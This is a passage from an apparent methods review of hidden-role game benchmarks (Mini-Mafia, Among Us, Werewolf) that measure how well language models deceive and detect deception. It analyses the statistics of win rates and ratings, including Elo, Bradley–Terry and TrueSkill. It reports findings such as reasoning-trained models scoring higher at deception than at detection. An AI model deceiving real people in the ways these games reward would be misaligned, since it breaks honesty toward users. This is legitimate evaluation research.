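|---|---|---|
| Deceiver model | 6.5 | 2% |
| Opponents | 17 | 13% |
| Deceiver × opponents | 4 | 1% |
| Speaking order | 5 | 1% |
| Name | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Leftover randomness | 42 | 83% |

The opponents affect the win rate far more than the deceiver does. The ten deceivers won an average of 49% of their games when Mistral 7B played the other roles, but 9% when Grok 3 Mini did. Average win rates for individual deceivers ranged from 20% for Llama 3.1 8B to 40% for DeepSeek V3.1. With only ten deceivers, the estimate of 6.5 is uncertain, and the data are consistent with values from about 4 to 12.

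The interaction is small but probably real, because the results vary more than chance would explain with 100 games per pairing. As the mafioso against a pair of DeepSeek opponents, DeepSeek V3.1 won 30% of games and Grok 3 Mini won 14%. Against GPT-5 Mini, Grok won 49% and DeepSeek 40%. This is one of the largest reversals in the data, so luck has probably exaggerated it.

Costa and Vicente called the players Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana. Across all roles, players called Bob won 55.96% of their games, the highest rate of the four, and players called Diana won 53.76%, the lowest. The difference is 2.20 points, with a standard error of 0.68. Picking out the highest and lowest rates after seeing the results exaggerates the difference somewhat, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain it.

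**Speaking order.** Detectives won 71.69% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.59% overall, a gain of 7.10 points (standard error 0.77). Mafiosi gained 6.04 points from speaking last, and villagers gained nothing. These figures understate the effect because the overall rates include the games in which the player spoke last, about a third of the total. Compared with the other two thirds, speaking last raised the win rate by about 9 points for mafiosi and nearly 11 for detectives, probably because nobody can answer the last speaker before the vote.

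The last speaker doesn't always have the advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes debates in which one strong model and two weak ones speak in turn and then settle on a majority answer. The strong model had 21 points more influence over the answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Influencing an answer differs from winning a game, and these debaters had no reason to lie, but the result suggests that evaluators need to measure the effect of speaking order separately for each format.

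Names and speaking order add little error to a model's average if the program assigns them at random. The typical effect of speaking order falls from 5 points in a single game to half a point in the average over 100 games. But if one model always spoke last, its average would be 6 points too high, which is about as large as the typical difference between deceivers.

**Seats.** The tournament by He and colleagues shuffles the seats before each game. They fitted separate ratings to early and late seats across all their competitive games, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Seat position may still affect the result, but it seems to affect most models similarly.

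Mini-Mafia has only one mafioso, and He and colleagues use the same model for every player on a team, so neither study can measure the effect of a teammate. That would require games in which different models play together on the deceiving side.

**Leftover randomness** is by far the largest source of variance in a single game. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) measured it more directly by repeating games of Spyfall, in which everyone except the spy knows a secret and the spy has to hide not knowing it. Each of 598 games was played three times, with the same models in the same matches, and the same side won all three times in only 62% of them. The agreement between runs, after allowing for chance, was 0.47. For a result with two possible values, this is approximately the share of the variance that the match itself explains, so about half of the variance came from randomness within the match.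 That share is smaller than in Mini-Mafia, probably because the Spyfall models differed more in ability.

Measuring leftover randomness requires repeated games, because with one game per pairing, nobody can tell whether a surprising result reflects the matchup or luck. Each repeat also has to be a new run, not a stored copy of an earlier one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks in which one language model judges the answers of others. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned an exact copy of an earlier answer because the service connecting to the models was storing old replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

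Games also may not be independent if the models remember earlier ones. In the poker matches run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, each model sees the full record of earlier hands within a block of 100, so luck in an early hand can affect how both sides play later. The team therefore calculates its confidence intervals from whole blocks rather than single hands.

### Reliability

A split-half test estimates reliability from past results, but it also follows directly from the variances. If σ²_D is the variance of the models' true win rates, σ²_e is the variance of luck in one game, and each model plays n games, then

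reliability = σ²_D / (σ²_D + σ²_e/n).

Suppose the true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of 0.5. The skill variance is 0.10² = 0.01, and the total variance of one game is 0.25, which leaves 0.24 for luck. The formula then simplifies to n/(n + 24). After one game, the reliability is 0.04. It rises to 0.29 after 10 games, 0.71 after 60 and 0.80 after 96. (The earlier split-half example gave 0.79 for 96 games because it rounded the luck variance up to 0.25.)

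Reliability also determines how much to discount a surprising score. If a model wins 64% of its first 60 games in this tournament, it is 14 points above average. The best estimate of its true advantage is about 0.71 × 14, or 10 points, assuming true win rates roughly follow a bell curve. Scores at the top of a leaderboard need this correction most, because models usually get there through both skill and good luck.

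Win rates and rankings can be highly reliable even when single games are unpredictable. In *Multicultural Spyfall*, the models' win rates across the three runs had a reliability of 0.93 as the spy and 0.98 on the other side, even though individual games often changed winner. In He and colleagues' data, the ranking from the hidden-role games has a reliability of 0.94. In Survivor, one of their other games, replaying the same deal changed the winner 73% of the time.

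These figures apply only to the models in each study. If the standard deviation of the true win rates were 0.05 instead of 0.10, 96 games would give a reliability of 0.49 instead of 0.80. The wide range of model sizes in He and colleagues' tournament makes a reliable ranking much easier to get. Anand found the same problem in judged benchmarks. When the comparison was limited to ten current frontier models, differences between them accounted for 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of questions. A reliability of 0.94 for a mixed group is therefore weak evidence that its top two models are in the right order.

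### Why more games may not be enough

The formula for reliability assumes that luck is the only source of error. But most leaderboards use a small set of opponents, and a deceiver may happen to do well against those particular models. If each deceiver plays n games, divided equally among k opponents, the error variance is

σ²_DO/k + σ²_e/n,

where σ²_DO is the variance of the interaction between deceivers and detectors. More games shrink only the part that contains n.

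Suppose there are six opponents and the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.10. Even after an unlimited number of games, each win rate would have a standard error of 0.10/√6, or about 4 percentage points, as an estimate of how the model would do against detectors in general. The standard error of the difference between two deceivers would be nearly 6 points. The next table shows the effect on reliability if the true win rates also have a standard deviation of 0.10. It assumes that every deceiver faces the same opponents, so differences in the opponents' overall strength cancel out.

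| Games per deceiver | 6 opponents | 24 opponents | A new opponent every game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 960 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With six opponents, playing ten times as many games raises the reliability from 0.71 to 0.84, and no number of games can raise it above 0.86. With 24 opponents, 960 games are enough for a reliability of 0.94.

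Anand used 350,000 judgments to demonstrate the same limit for judged benchmarks, where judges correspond to opponents and questions to games. With a single judge, the reliability of scores on MT-Bench could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the models answered. The limit rose to about 0.80 when Anand included only current judges. It was 0.986 when judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one separately. The limit always exists, but how much it matters depends on the size of the interaction.

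In Mini-Mafia, the interaction is much smaller than 0.10. Its standard deviation is about 4 points, which leaves an error of 1.7 points in each deceiver's win rate with five opponents. Luck over the 500 games adds another 1.9 points, for a combined error of about 2.6. More games against the same five opponents could reduce the combined error to 1.7 at best.

He and colleagues also found little sign that a model's rating depends on how strong its opponents are. They recalculated each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents, and it changed by only 8 points on average, on a scale where their top and bottom models are 200 points apart. This is reassuring about the overall leaderboard, but the check pools 18 games and both sides of the hidden-role games, so it could miss an interaction that affects only deceivers.

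In another of their results, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against the other models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini. This gap is not strong evidence of an interaction, because it arises mainly from GPT-5-mini's villagers being much better than the others, which would lower any werewolf's win rate. An interaction would mean that these villagers lower the win rate of GPT-5-mini's werewolves by more or less than that of other models' werewolves.

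The limit applies only to claims that go beyond the opponents in the test. Enough games will settle a claim that A does better than B against these six models, because the matchups are part of what that claim describes. But readers usually want to know how a model would do against untested opponents, and the number of opponents then matters as well as the number of games.

The rules and the prompt set similar limits, because a model may be unusually good at one game or respond unusually well to one set of instructions. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play 50 computer-generated card games. The variance from models being better at some games than others was about a third (0.34) of the variance from overall differences between models. Without correcting for luck, the ratio would have been 0.62, so nearly half of the apparent specialisation was noise. Leaving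 out one very weak model raised the corrected ratio to 0.65, though with a wide margin of error.

The problem can be worse for tests of model safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models on four benchmarks, each with four kinds of supporting software. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether the combined ranking was useful or meaningless.

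Costa and Vicente tested the effect of the prompt by replacing their roughly 800-word instructions with a 12-word version. The models' deception scores under the two prompts correlated at only 0.5 ± 0.2. If the repeat experiment was as large as the original, luck alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.9. The change therefore probably helped or hurt some models more than others, and playing more games with just one of the prompts would not have shown this difference.

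## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings for deceivers

In Mini-Mafia, a deceiver's win rate depended far more on its opponents than on which model was deceiving. Rating systems adjust for this by estimating all players' strengths together, so that beating a strong opponent counts more than beating a weak one. Many hidden-role leaderboards use Elo ratings, originally developed for chess, or a similar method.

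### How an Elo rating works

An Elo rating summarises a player's strength in one number, and the odds of winning depend only on the gap between two players' ratings. By convention, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. If A is d points ahead of B and wins with probability E, then

E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400), so E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

E is A's expected score. The log-odds of A winning are about d/174, because 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10 is about 174. Near even odds, a seven-point change in d changes E by about one percentage point.

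After each game, the system compares the result S (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with E and adjusts the rating:

new R = R + K(S − E).

The constant K controls how far a rating can move after one game. Suppose an impostor rated 1600 faces crewmates rated 1500. The 100-point gap gives E = 0.64. With K = 32, a win adds 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points and a loss subtracts 32 × 0.64 = 20.5. The gains and losses cancel out on average if the impostor wins 64% of such games. If it wins more often than that, its rating rises until E matches its actual win rate.

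The update rule can be derived from the log-likelihood of one result, S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E). The slope of this function with respect to R is (S − E)/174, so each update moves the rating a small step in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the update is exactly proportional to the slope only for the logistic curve used above. Arpad Elo's original version used the normal curve, which gives similar ratings.

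### Fitting all the games at once

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, has the same formula for E but chooses all the ratings together. It picks the ratings that make the full set of results most probable, by maximising

L = Π E(i beats j)^(number of times i beat j),

where the product runs over every ordered pair of players. At the maximum, S − E adds up to zero over each player's games, so the ratings predict exactly as many wins as the player actually had. If A beat B in 64 of 100 games and nobody else played, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36) = 100 points. With more players, a computer finds the ratings by logistic regression.

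Both methods assume that advantages are additive. If A beats B 75% of the time (a gap of 191 points) and B beats C 75% of the time, then A should beat C 90% of the time. Neither method can represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

Elo and Bradley–Terry treat time differently. Bradley–Terry assumes that players' strengths stay fixed and ignores the order of games. Elo gives recent games more weight, which is useful for people, who improve and decline. But models don't change between releases, as Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* points out, and they can play many games simultaneously, so the order of play is arbitrary. *am-ELO* (2025) attributes Elo's instability in model evaluations to its design for players whose strength changes. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023,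 and *GenAI Arena* (2024) followed its example.

Elo can predict results better than Bradley–Terry when some models have played far more games than others. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes, in which some models had 954 match-ups and others up to 30,416. Elo predicted unseen votes with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry, which overrated models that won most of their match-ups, such as GPT-4 Turbo. On a second dataset, where every model had about 500 match-ups, the methods tied at 0.87. Researchers who run their own tournament can avoid the problem by scheduling a similar number of games for each model. They may still need a small penalty on extreme ratings, because otherwise a model that wins every game has an infinite Bradley–Terry rating.

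### The Among Us study

The best-known use of Elo for deception is in a text version of the game *Among Us*, which Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The game has five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step limit. Whenever a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss for three rounds and then vote. The models received the rules but no examples or suggested strategies.

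Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 popular models from April 2025, at a cost of $2,000, assigning models to seats at random. Every model started with a Deception Elo of 1500, which changed only when the model played as an impostor. After each game, the program calculated each impostor's expected score against the average rating of the five crewmates and updated the impostor's rating with K = 32. Models also had a similar Detection Elo for their games as crewmates. The published ratings are averages over 1,000 bootstrap samples, each a set of games drawn at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed.

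Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher Deception Elo than the others. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted each model's Deception Elo against its Detection Elo and drew a line with a slope of 1 through the averages. Most models trained on tasks with reinforcement learning were above the line. Newer models also had higher Deception Elo, but not higher Detection Elo. The study concludes that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection.

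In a separate set of 400 games, each side was played entirely by one model. Llama 3.3 70B did better as the impostor, and Phi-4, a smaller model, did better as the crewmate. GPT-4o-mini also scored every step of these games for lying and deception, but its instructions included each player's role, so the deception scores may partly reflect those roles.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe their test as measuring capability to deceive, not willingness. Ratings based on wins mix the two, because a model that is reluctant to lie may lose games it could have won. Several teams in the 944-agent competition described in *MINDGAMES* (2026) reported that their models were unwilling to lie outright as mafiosi.

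The 2,054 games had 4,108 impostor seats, or about 228 for each of the 18 models if the program assigned them evenly. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/228), or 3.3 percentage points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of 4.7 points. Two models therefore need to be about 9 points apart before luck is an unlikely explanation. The win rates ran from roughly 35% to 60%, so the best impostors were clearly better than the worst. But with 18 models spread over 25 points, neighbouring models are only 1.5 points apart on average, so their order is mostly unreliable.

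A standard error of 3.3 points in win rate corresponds to about 23 Elo points. The spread of the models' ratings is less clear, because one chart in *Among Us* shows Deception Elo on a scale from 1500 to 1900, and another chart of the same games uses a scale from 1350 to 1650. Two models with win rates of 35% and 60% against equally strong crewmates would have ratings 178 points apart.

### Seven players, one result

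Both impostors win or lose together, so the 4,108 seats produced only 2,054 separate results. This barely affects the standard error of one model's win rate, because a model rarely had itself as a partner. If the program drew each seat independently, the shared results raise that error by about 3%. The effect is larger when one model fills both seats, as in the games between Llama and Phi-4. Counting seats there would treat 100 games as 200 results and understate the standard error as 3.5 points instead of 5.

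The formula also leaves out the partner. An impostor rated 1600 has the same expected score whether its partner is rated 1300 or 1800. Assigning partners at random evens this out over many games, but it also changes what the rating measures. If a team's strength is the average of its two members' strengths, making one impostor 100 points stronger raises the team's strength by only 50 points, so Deception Elo shows half the advantage that a team of two copies of that impostor would have.

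The dilution is worse for crewmates. One crewmate is a fifth of its team, so a 100-point improvement in detection would raise the team by only 20 points. A model that improved equally at both roles would gain 2.5 times as much Deception Elo as Detection Elo, and would appear above a line with a slope of 1. The chart that compares the two roles does cover a wider range for deception (about 300 points) than for detection (about 150). The unequal dilution could explain much of the reinforcement-learning result even if those models had improved equally at both roles.

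The lack of a trend in Detection Elo has the same weakness. Each model had about 571 crewmate seats, so its Detection Elo has a standard error of about 15 points. A real improvement of 100 points would show up as a gain of only 20, which is easy to miss.

The assumption about averages may be too pessimistic. One perceptive crewmate could persuade the other four, and so have much more than a fifth of the influence. The games with a single model on each side avoid the dilution, and their result is in the same direction as the main finding. But a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from differences in size or general ability. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so their results may be a poor measure of detection.

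Averaging the opponents' ratings can also misstate how hard a team is to deceive. Five crewmates rated 1500 have the same average as four rated 1400 and one rated 1900. An impostor rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.5 against either team, but the second team has a strong detector who might expose it. If its real chance against that team is 35%, then with a K-factor of 32 it loses an average of 32 × 0.15, or 4.8 points, each time they meet. Random seating spreads these losses fairly over many games, but in a small tournament one deceiver could easily meet the strong detector more often than another.

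### Game balance in the ratings

Elo's formula gives two equally rated sides an even chance of winning, but the rules of a hidden-role game often don't. In the seven-player Werewolf game with two deceivers and no special roles, random voting gives the deceivers 77.1% of wins. If identical players voted randomly over many games, the deceivers' ratings would rise and the detectors' would fall until the gap reached 400 × log₁₀(0.771/0.229), or 211 points. The deceivers would look far more skilled, even though neither side had any skill. The same thing happens in Chameleon, where random play gives the deceiving side a 200-point advantage, according to He and colleagues.

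The usual solution comes from sports with a home advantage. A constant H goes into the expected score:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−(deceiver's rating − detector's rating + H)/400)).

Szczecinski notes that one set of football ratings uses a home advantage of H = 100, so a home team wins about 64% of matches against an equal opponent. He also suggests using H for other fixed advantages, such as playing white in chess. In a hidden-role game, H is the advantage of being on the deceivers' side.

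*Among Us* has no term for a constant advantage to one side, but this doesn't affect comparisons among deceivers much, because they all get roughly the same bonus or penalty. Drawing the line through the average ratings also removes any constant advantage from the comparison between roles, though it doesn't correct the slope. Leaving the term out would matter more if each model had one rating for both roles, because models may not play each side equally often.

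The value of H depends on easily overlooked details of the rules. In the main description in *Among Us*, impostors win once they outnumber the crewmates, but in the sample prompt for players, equal numbers are enough.

### Why a running Elo never settles

With a fixed K, every result moves the rating, even after thousands of games. This noise is easy to calculate for a player that wins about half its games against opponents with fixed ratings. Let v be the variance of the player's rating around its true value, and let s = 174.

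- Each update adds random movement with a variance of about K²/4, because S − E is about ½ or −½.
- Each update also pulls the rating back towards its true value by a fraction K/(4s) of the error, which reduces the variance by about v × K/(2s).

The variance stops changing when these are equal, which happens at

v = K × s/2.

For K = 32, the variance is about 2,780 and the typical error is 53 points, however many games the player has played. Szczecinski checked the formula in a simulation with 30 players. With an average K of 20, the predicted typical error was 41.7 points and the simulated error was 42.0. With K = 60, the prediction was 72 and the simulated error was 76.

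An impostor in the Among Us study had about 228 games. A Bradley–Terry fit to all of them would have an error of 23 points. A single run of Elo has an error of 53 points, about what Bradley–Terry would have after 43 games, so it loses roughly four-fifths of the evidence.

Lowering K reduces the noise but makes the rating slower to settle. A rating covers about two-thirds of the distance to its long-run average in 4s/K games, which is 22 games for K = 32. Halving the noise means dividing K by four, which makes the rating take four times as many games to settle. Cortez and Tossounian's *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that ratings with a fixed K converge to a stable spread of values instead of a single value, and that the error shrinks in proportion to √K when K is small. It also points out that even the average of this spread is typically slightly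 wrong.

The noise in the gap between two players' ratings is √(K × s), or 75 points at K = 32. Szczecinski suggests treating this as the minimum gap for calling one player better, and even at that gap the order has a 16% chance of being wrong. By this standard, the official chess rankings of March 2026 were too close to tell who was best, because each of the top 20 players was less than 20 points ahead of the next.

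### What bootstrap samples can fix

The published ratings in *Among Us* are averages over 1,000 bootstrap samples. If the program processes each sample in the order it was drawn, every run ends with a different random sequence of games, so the errors from game order largely cancel in the average. The remaining error comes mainly from luck in the original 2,054 games, so the average should be almost as accurate as a Bradley–Terry rating, with an error of around 23 points.

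*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) computed Elo ratings from the same 1,000 simulated results shuffled into different orders. When one model won 51% or 55% of the time, a single order often failed to show which model was better. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders made them stable.

Stable ratings can still be wrong. In one of the simulations, model B beat model C 51% of the time, but C's rating, averaged over 100 reshuffles of the games, was 19 points higher. The standard errors were only about half a point because they measured only the effect of game order. The ranking was probably wrong because K was 1, and at that setting a rating needs about 700 games to move two-thirds of the way to its long-run average. With K = 16, the average ratings put the two models in the right order.

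Bootstrap intervals can be too wide. Each run's final rating depends mostly on the last few dozen games in its sample, so the 1,000 ratings have a spread of about 53 points instead of 23. A 90% interval would then extend 87 points either side of the average, when about 38 would be enough. The intervals in *Among Us* may therefore be more than twice as wide as necessary, while its average ratings are more precise than the intervals suggest. Fitting Bradley–Terry to each sample would avoid the excess width.

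A 95% interval normally runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap ratings. *GenAI Arena* instead uses the lowest and highest ratings, so its intervals get wider as the number of bootstrap samples grows.

Even a correct bootstrap interval covers only the chance variation between sets of games from the same tournament. It leaves out uncertainty from new opponents, rules and prompts, as well as errors that affect every bootstrap sample equally, such as ignoring the partner's strength.

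### TrueSkill for teams

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, rates individuals from team results. Each player has an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. *TextArena* (2025), a collection of text games with a public leaderboard, starts every model at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and *MINDGAMES* uses the same values.

In each game, a player performs at their skill level plus some random variation with a standard deviation of β, usually 25/6. The team with the higher total performance wins. For a game with n players, let

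c² = (sum of all players' σ²) + nβ², and t = (winners' total μ − losers' total μ)/c.

The predicted chance of the result is Φ(t), the area under the normal curve to the left of t. Let φ(t) be the height of the curve at t, and let g = φ(t)/Φ(t). Each winner's μ rises by g × σ²/c and each loser's μ falls by g × σ²/c, using each player's own σ. Ratings change more after surprising results, which have a larger g, and the most uncertain ratings change most. The update also multiplies every player's σ² by 1 − g(g + t)σ²/c², so uncertainty falls with each game.

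TrueSkill thus accounts for partners, which *Among Us* does not. But it adds up the skills of each team's members, which works badly when teams differ in size. Suppose six new players start a game of Mafia with two deceivers and four villagers. The team totals are 50 and 100, so TrueSkill gives the deceivers a 1.4% chance of winning. Each deceiver would gain 7.7 points for a win and lose only 0.1 for a defeat. A model could therefore climb the leaderboard quickly by being a deceiver in a game that favours deceivers. Comparing average skills instead of totals would remove the effect of team size, but the formula would still need a term for the advantage the rules give one side.

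Like Elo, TrueSkill uses only the final result, not what caused it. In the final stage of the competition described in *MINDGAMES*, 50.3% of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid action, such as trying to protect a dead player. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the rankings partly reward agents for surviving other players' errors. Requiring at least 50 games per agent reduced the uncertainty but could not correct this bias.

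The choice of rating system matters more in a small tournament than in a large one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues applied Elo, OpenSkill (a system similar to TrueSkill) and a method with separate skills for each role to their 31,472 Werewolf games. All three ranked the models in much the same order, although Elo and OpenSkill separated the best ones poorly. With so many games, the models probably played similar mixes of roles, which is less likely in a small tournament.

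The team computes its Elo ratings by comparing each winner with each loser. One eight-player game with two werewolves can produce 2 × 6 = 12 comparisons but only one independent result. Treating these comparisons as 12 separate games would make the standard errors about 3.5 times too small. The team avoids this by resampling whole games.

### A better rating from the same games

A Bradley–Terry model can correct most of these faults without any new games. Every game counts once, and the log-odds that the deceivers win are

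(H + average D of the deceivers − average V of the detectors)/174.

D is a model's rating as a deceiver, V is its rating as a detector, and H is the side advantage. Raising every D by ten points and lowering H by ten would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researcher has to fix the averages of D and V at zero. H then reflects both the rules and the general level of play on each side.

Foaster's Werewolf leaderboard, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, already uses separate ratings for each role. Standard software can also estimate the side term. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind Chatbot Arena's current leaderboards, fits Bradley–Terry models with additional features of each comparison, which it uses to correct for writing style. A researcher could enter the side as another such feature, though games with several models per team would need some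 changes to the code. The Bradley–Terry model would still use team averages, so it could miss the effect of one outstanding detector.

Ratings need a rule for games without a winner, such as 20 of the 100 in *WOLF*. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two ratings together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ignoring ties when updating ratings made Bradley–Terry predictions about 1% better, but its data came from comparisons of models' answers. An unfinished Werewolf game may mean that the werewolves avoided detection, so ignoring it could understate their skill. Fitting the ratings once with unfinished games counted as ties and once without them would show whether the choice changes the results.

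To get the intervals, the researcher draws complete games with replacement, including all their players, refits the rating model, and repeats this about 1,000 times. To test whether A deceives better than B, the researcher calculates the gap between their D ratings in each sample. If the middle 95% of those gaps are all above zero, luck in the games is unlikely to explain A's lead. Checking whether A's and B's separate intervals overlap is less accurate.

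For the Among Us study, the model would have 35 free parameters, estimated from 2,054 games. Its ratings would describe whole teams of one model, so the standard errors would be larger than for the published ratings, at about 46 points for deception (2 × 23) and 73 for detection (5 × 14.5). These are too large to rank most individual models. But if half of the 18 models were trained with reinforcement learning and half were not, the difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of about 22 points for deception and 34 for detection. That would be precise enough to detect a large difference between the effects of reinforcement learning on deception and on detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have released summaries of all 2,054 games, so other researchers could try this analysis.

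## Rating models with a separate parameter for each role

A werewolf may win because the seer never spoke up or because the villagers didn't believe the seer. A rating that averages over the whole village can't distinguish these cases. Costa and Vicente's four-player game, Mini-Mafia, assigns informing and judging to different players, so a model can have a separate parameter for each role.

### One exchange between three players

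At night, one villager dies and the detective learns who the mafioso is. Nobody makes any choices during this phase, so a mafioso can't win by picking good targets. The detective then usually votes for the mafioso and the mafioso votes for the detective, so the one remaining villager decides the outcome.

In one of the printed games, GPT-5 Mini, as the detective, named the mafioso in its first message. Claude Sonnet 4, as the villager, called this "a very bold claim to make so quickly". It later wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, but it voted against the detective, and the mafioso won.

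If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, Costa and Vicente's formula is

logit(p) = v × (m − d).

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference x = m − d. The formula follows from three assumptions, or axioms.

- The log-odds depend only on v and x, so logit(p) = f(v, x).
- If the mafioso and the detective are equally skilled, the villager votes at random. So f(v, 0) = 0 for every v.
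- If the villager has no sensitivity, it also votes at random. So f(0, x) = 0 for every x.

Near zero, a smooth function of two variables is approximately

f(v, x) ≈ a + bv + cx + ev² + gx² + hvx.

The second assumption holds for every v only if a, b and e are zero. The third holds for every x only if c and g are also zero. This leaves only hvx, and we can choose units for v so that h equals 1.

The parameter v measures how strongly the villager's vote follows the more persuasive player, so Costa and Vicente's name for it, "detection", is slightly misleading. A higher v helps the village when the detective makes the better case, but it helps the mafioso when the mafioso is more persuasive.

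The axioms also imply that, for a given mafioso and detective, every villager with a positive v should favour the same one of the two. But with Mistral 7B in both roles, the mafioso won 30 of 100 games when Grok 3 Mini was the villager and 57 of 100 when Claude Opus 4.1 was. Opus is normally a good villager, and its side won 62% to 93% of games with the other four mafioso-detective pairs. The 27-point gap has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Luck has probably exaggerated it, since it is one of the worst conflicts in the data, but some villagers may also respond to the way a particular model talks, which a single v can't capture.

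### A worked prediction

Three published win counts are enough to predict the result of an unplayed match. DeepSeek V3.1 is the villager in all three. For convenience, we can set its v to 1 and its m to 0.

1. With DeepSeek as the mafioso and the detective, the mafioso won 30% of games. The logit is −0.85, so DeepSeek's d is 0.85.
2. With DeepSeek as the mafioso and Llama 3.1 8B as the detective, the mafioso won 83%. The logit is 1.59, so Llama's d is −1.59.
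3. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the mafioso and DeepSeek as the detective, the mafioso won 17%. The logit is −1.59, so Sonnet's m is −1.59 + 0.85 = −0.74.

If Sonnet is the mafioso and Llama is the detective, the predicted logit is −0.74 + 1.59 = 0.85, which gives Sonnet a 70% chance of winning. Each count comes from only 100 games, so a 95% interval for this prediction is about 50% to 85%. The mafioso's chance would rise to 84% with a villager of v = 2 and fall to 50% with a villager of v = 0.

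### Fixing the scale and fitting the parameters

The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every m and d, or if you double every m and d and halve every v. Because these versions fit any data equally well, Costa and Vicente set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1 by convention. A model's deception score is therefore relative to the other models in the test. Adding a very weak mafioso would lower the average and so raise every other model's score, even though those models hadn't changed.

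Ten models with three parameters each make 30 unknowns. Costa and Vicente estimate them with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior that describes which values are plausible before seeing any games. Their prior for each parameter is a bell curve centred on zero. If a combination of models has a mafioso win probability of p, the chance of seeing w mafioso wins in 100 games is proportional to pʷ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʷ. Multiplying these chances together over all the combinations, and then by the prior, gives the relative plausibility of each set of 30 values.

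A computer then draws 4,000 sets of values, with more plausible sets more likely to appear. The spread of a model's m across the draws shows how uncertain the estimate is. To test whether A deceives better than B, a researcher can count the draws in which A's m is higher. The share of such draws is the probability that A's m is higher, assuming that the formula and the prior are reasonable. The prior also keeps the estimates finite when results are lopsided, such as Llama's single win in 100 games as the mafioso against two copies of Grok.

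### How well the formula predicts

The experiment tested all ten models in all three roles, each time against the same five pairs of opponents. That makes 150 combinations, but the five in which one model plays all three roles are each counted three times. The 14,000 games therefore cover 140 distinct combinations.

To test the formula, Costa and Vicente set aside 28 combinations, fitted the parameters to the other 112, and predicted the win rates for the 28. They did this five times, so that every combination was set aside once. They measured error with the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed win rates. The formula scored 0.0073, which is 77% lower than the 0.0312 for a constant guess.

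The paper describes its baseline as a constant guess of 50%, but that guess scores 0.052 on the published win counts. A constant guess of 35%, the mafiosi's average win rate, scores 0.031. The reported baseline therefore seems to be the 35% guess, which is harder to beat, so the formula does better than the description implies.

Luck accounts for part of the remaining error. With 100 games per combination, even the true win probabilities would give an error of about 0.002. The other 0.005 comes from the formula and corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference of 6.5 points between deceivers in Mini-Mafia.

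Most of the variation in win rates comes from the detective and the villager, so the formula could predict well without measuring deception accurately. A more demanding test would compare the formula with a version that gives all ten models the same m. If that version predicted almost as well, the deception scores would add little to the predictions.

### Different models are best at different jobs

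The next table shows each model's share of wins in each role, calculated from the published counts. Each figure covers 500 games and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Costa and Vicente found that rankings based on these counts closely match those from the formula.

| Model | As mafioso | As detective | As villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
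| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 71% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 74% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 68% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 23% | 56% |

Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, is clearly the best villager, 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 is one of the better mafiosi but ranks last as a villager. Its votes were right 50.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while Grok's were right 85.7% of the time. Sonnet's judgment is clearly poor, but its last place is uncertain because it is only one or two points behind Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 Mini's first place as a detective is equally uncertain.

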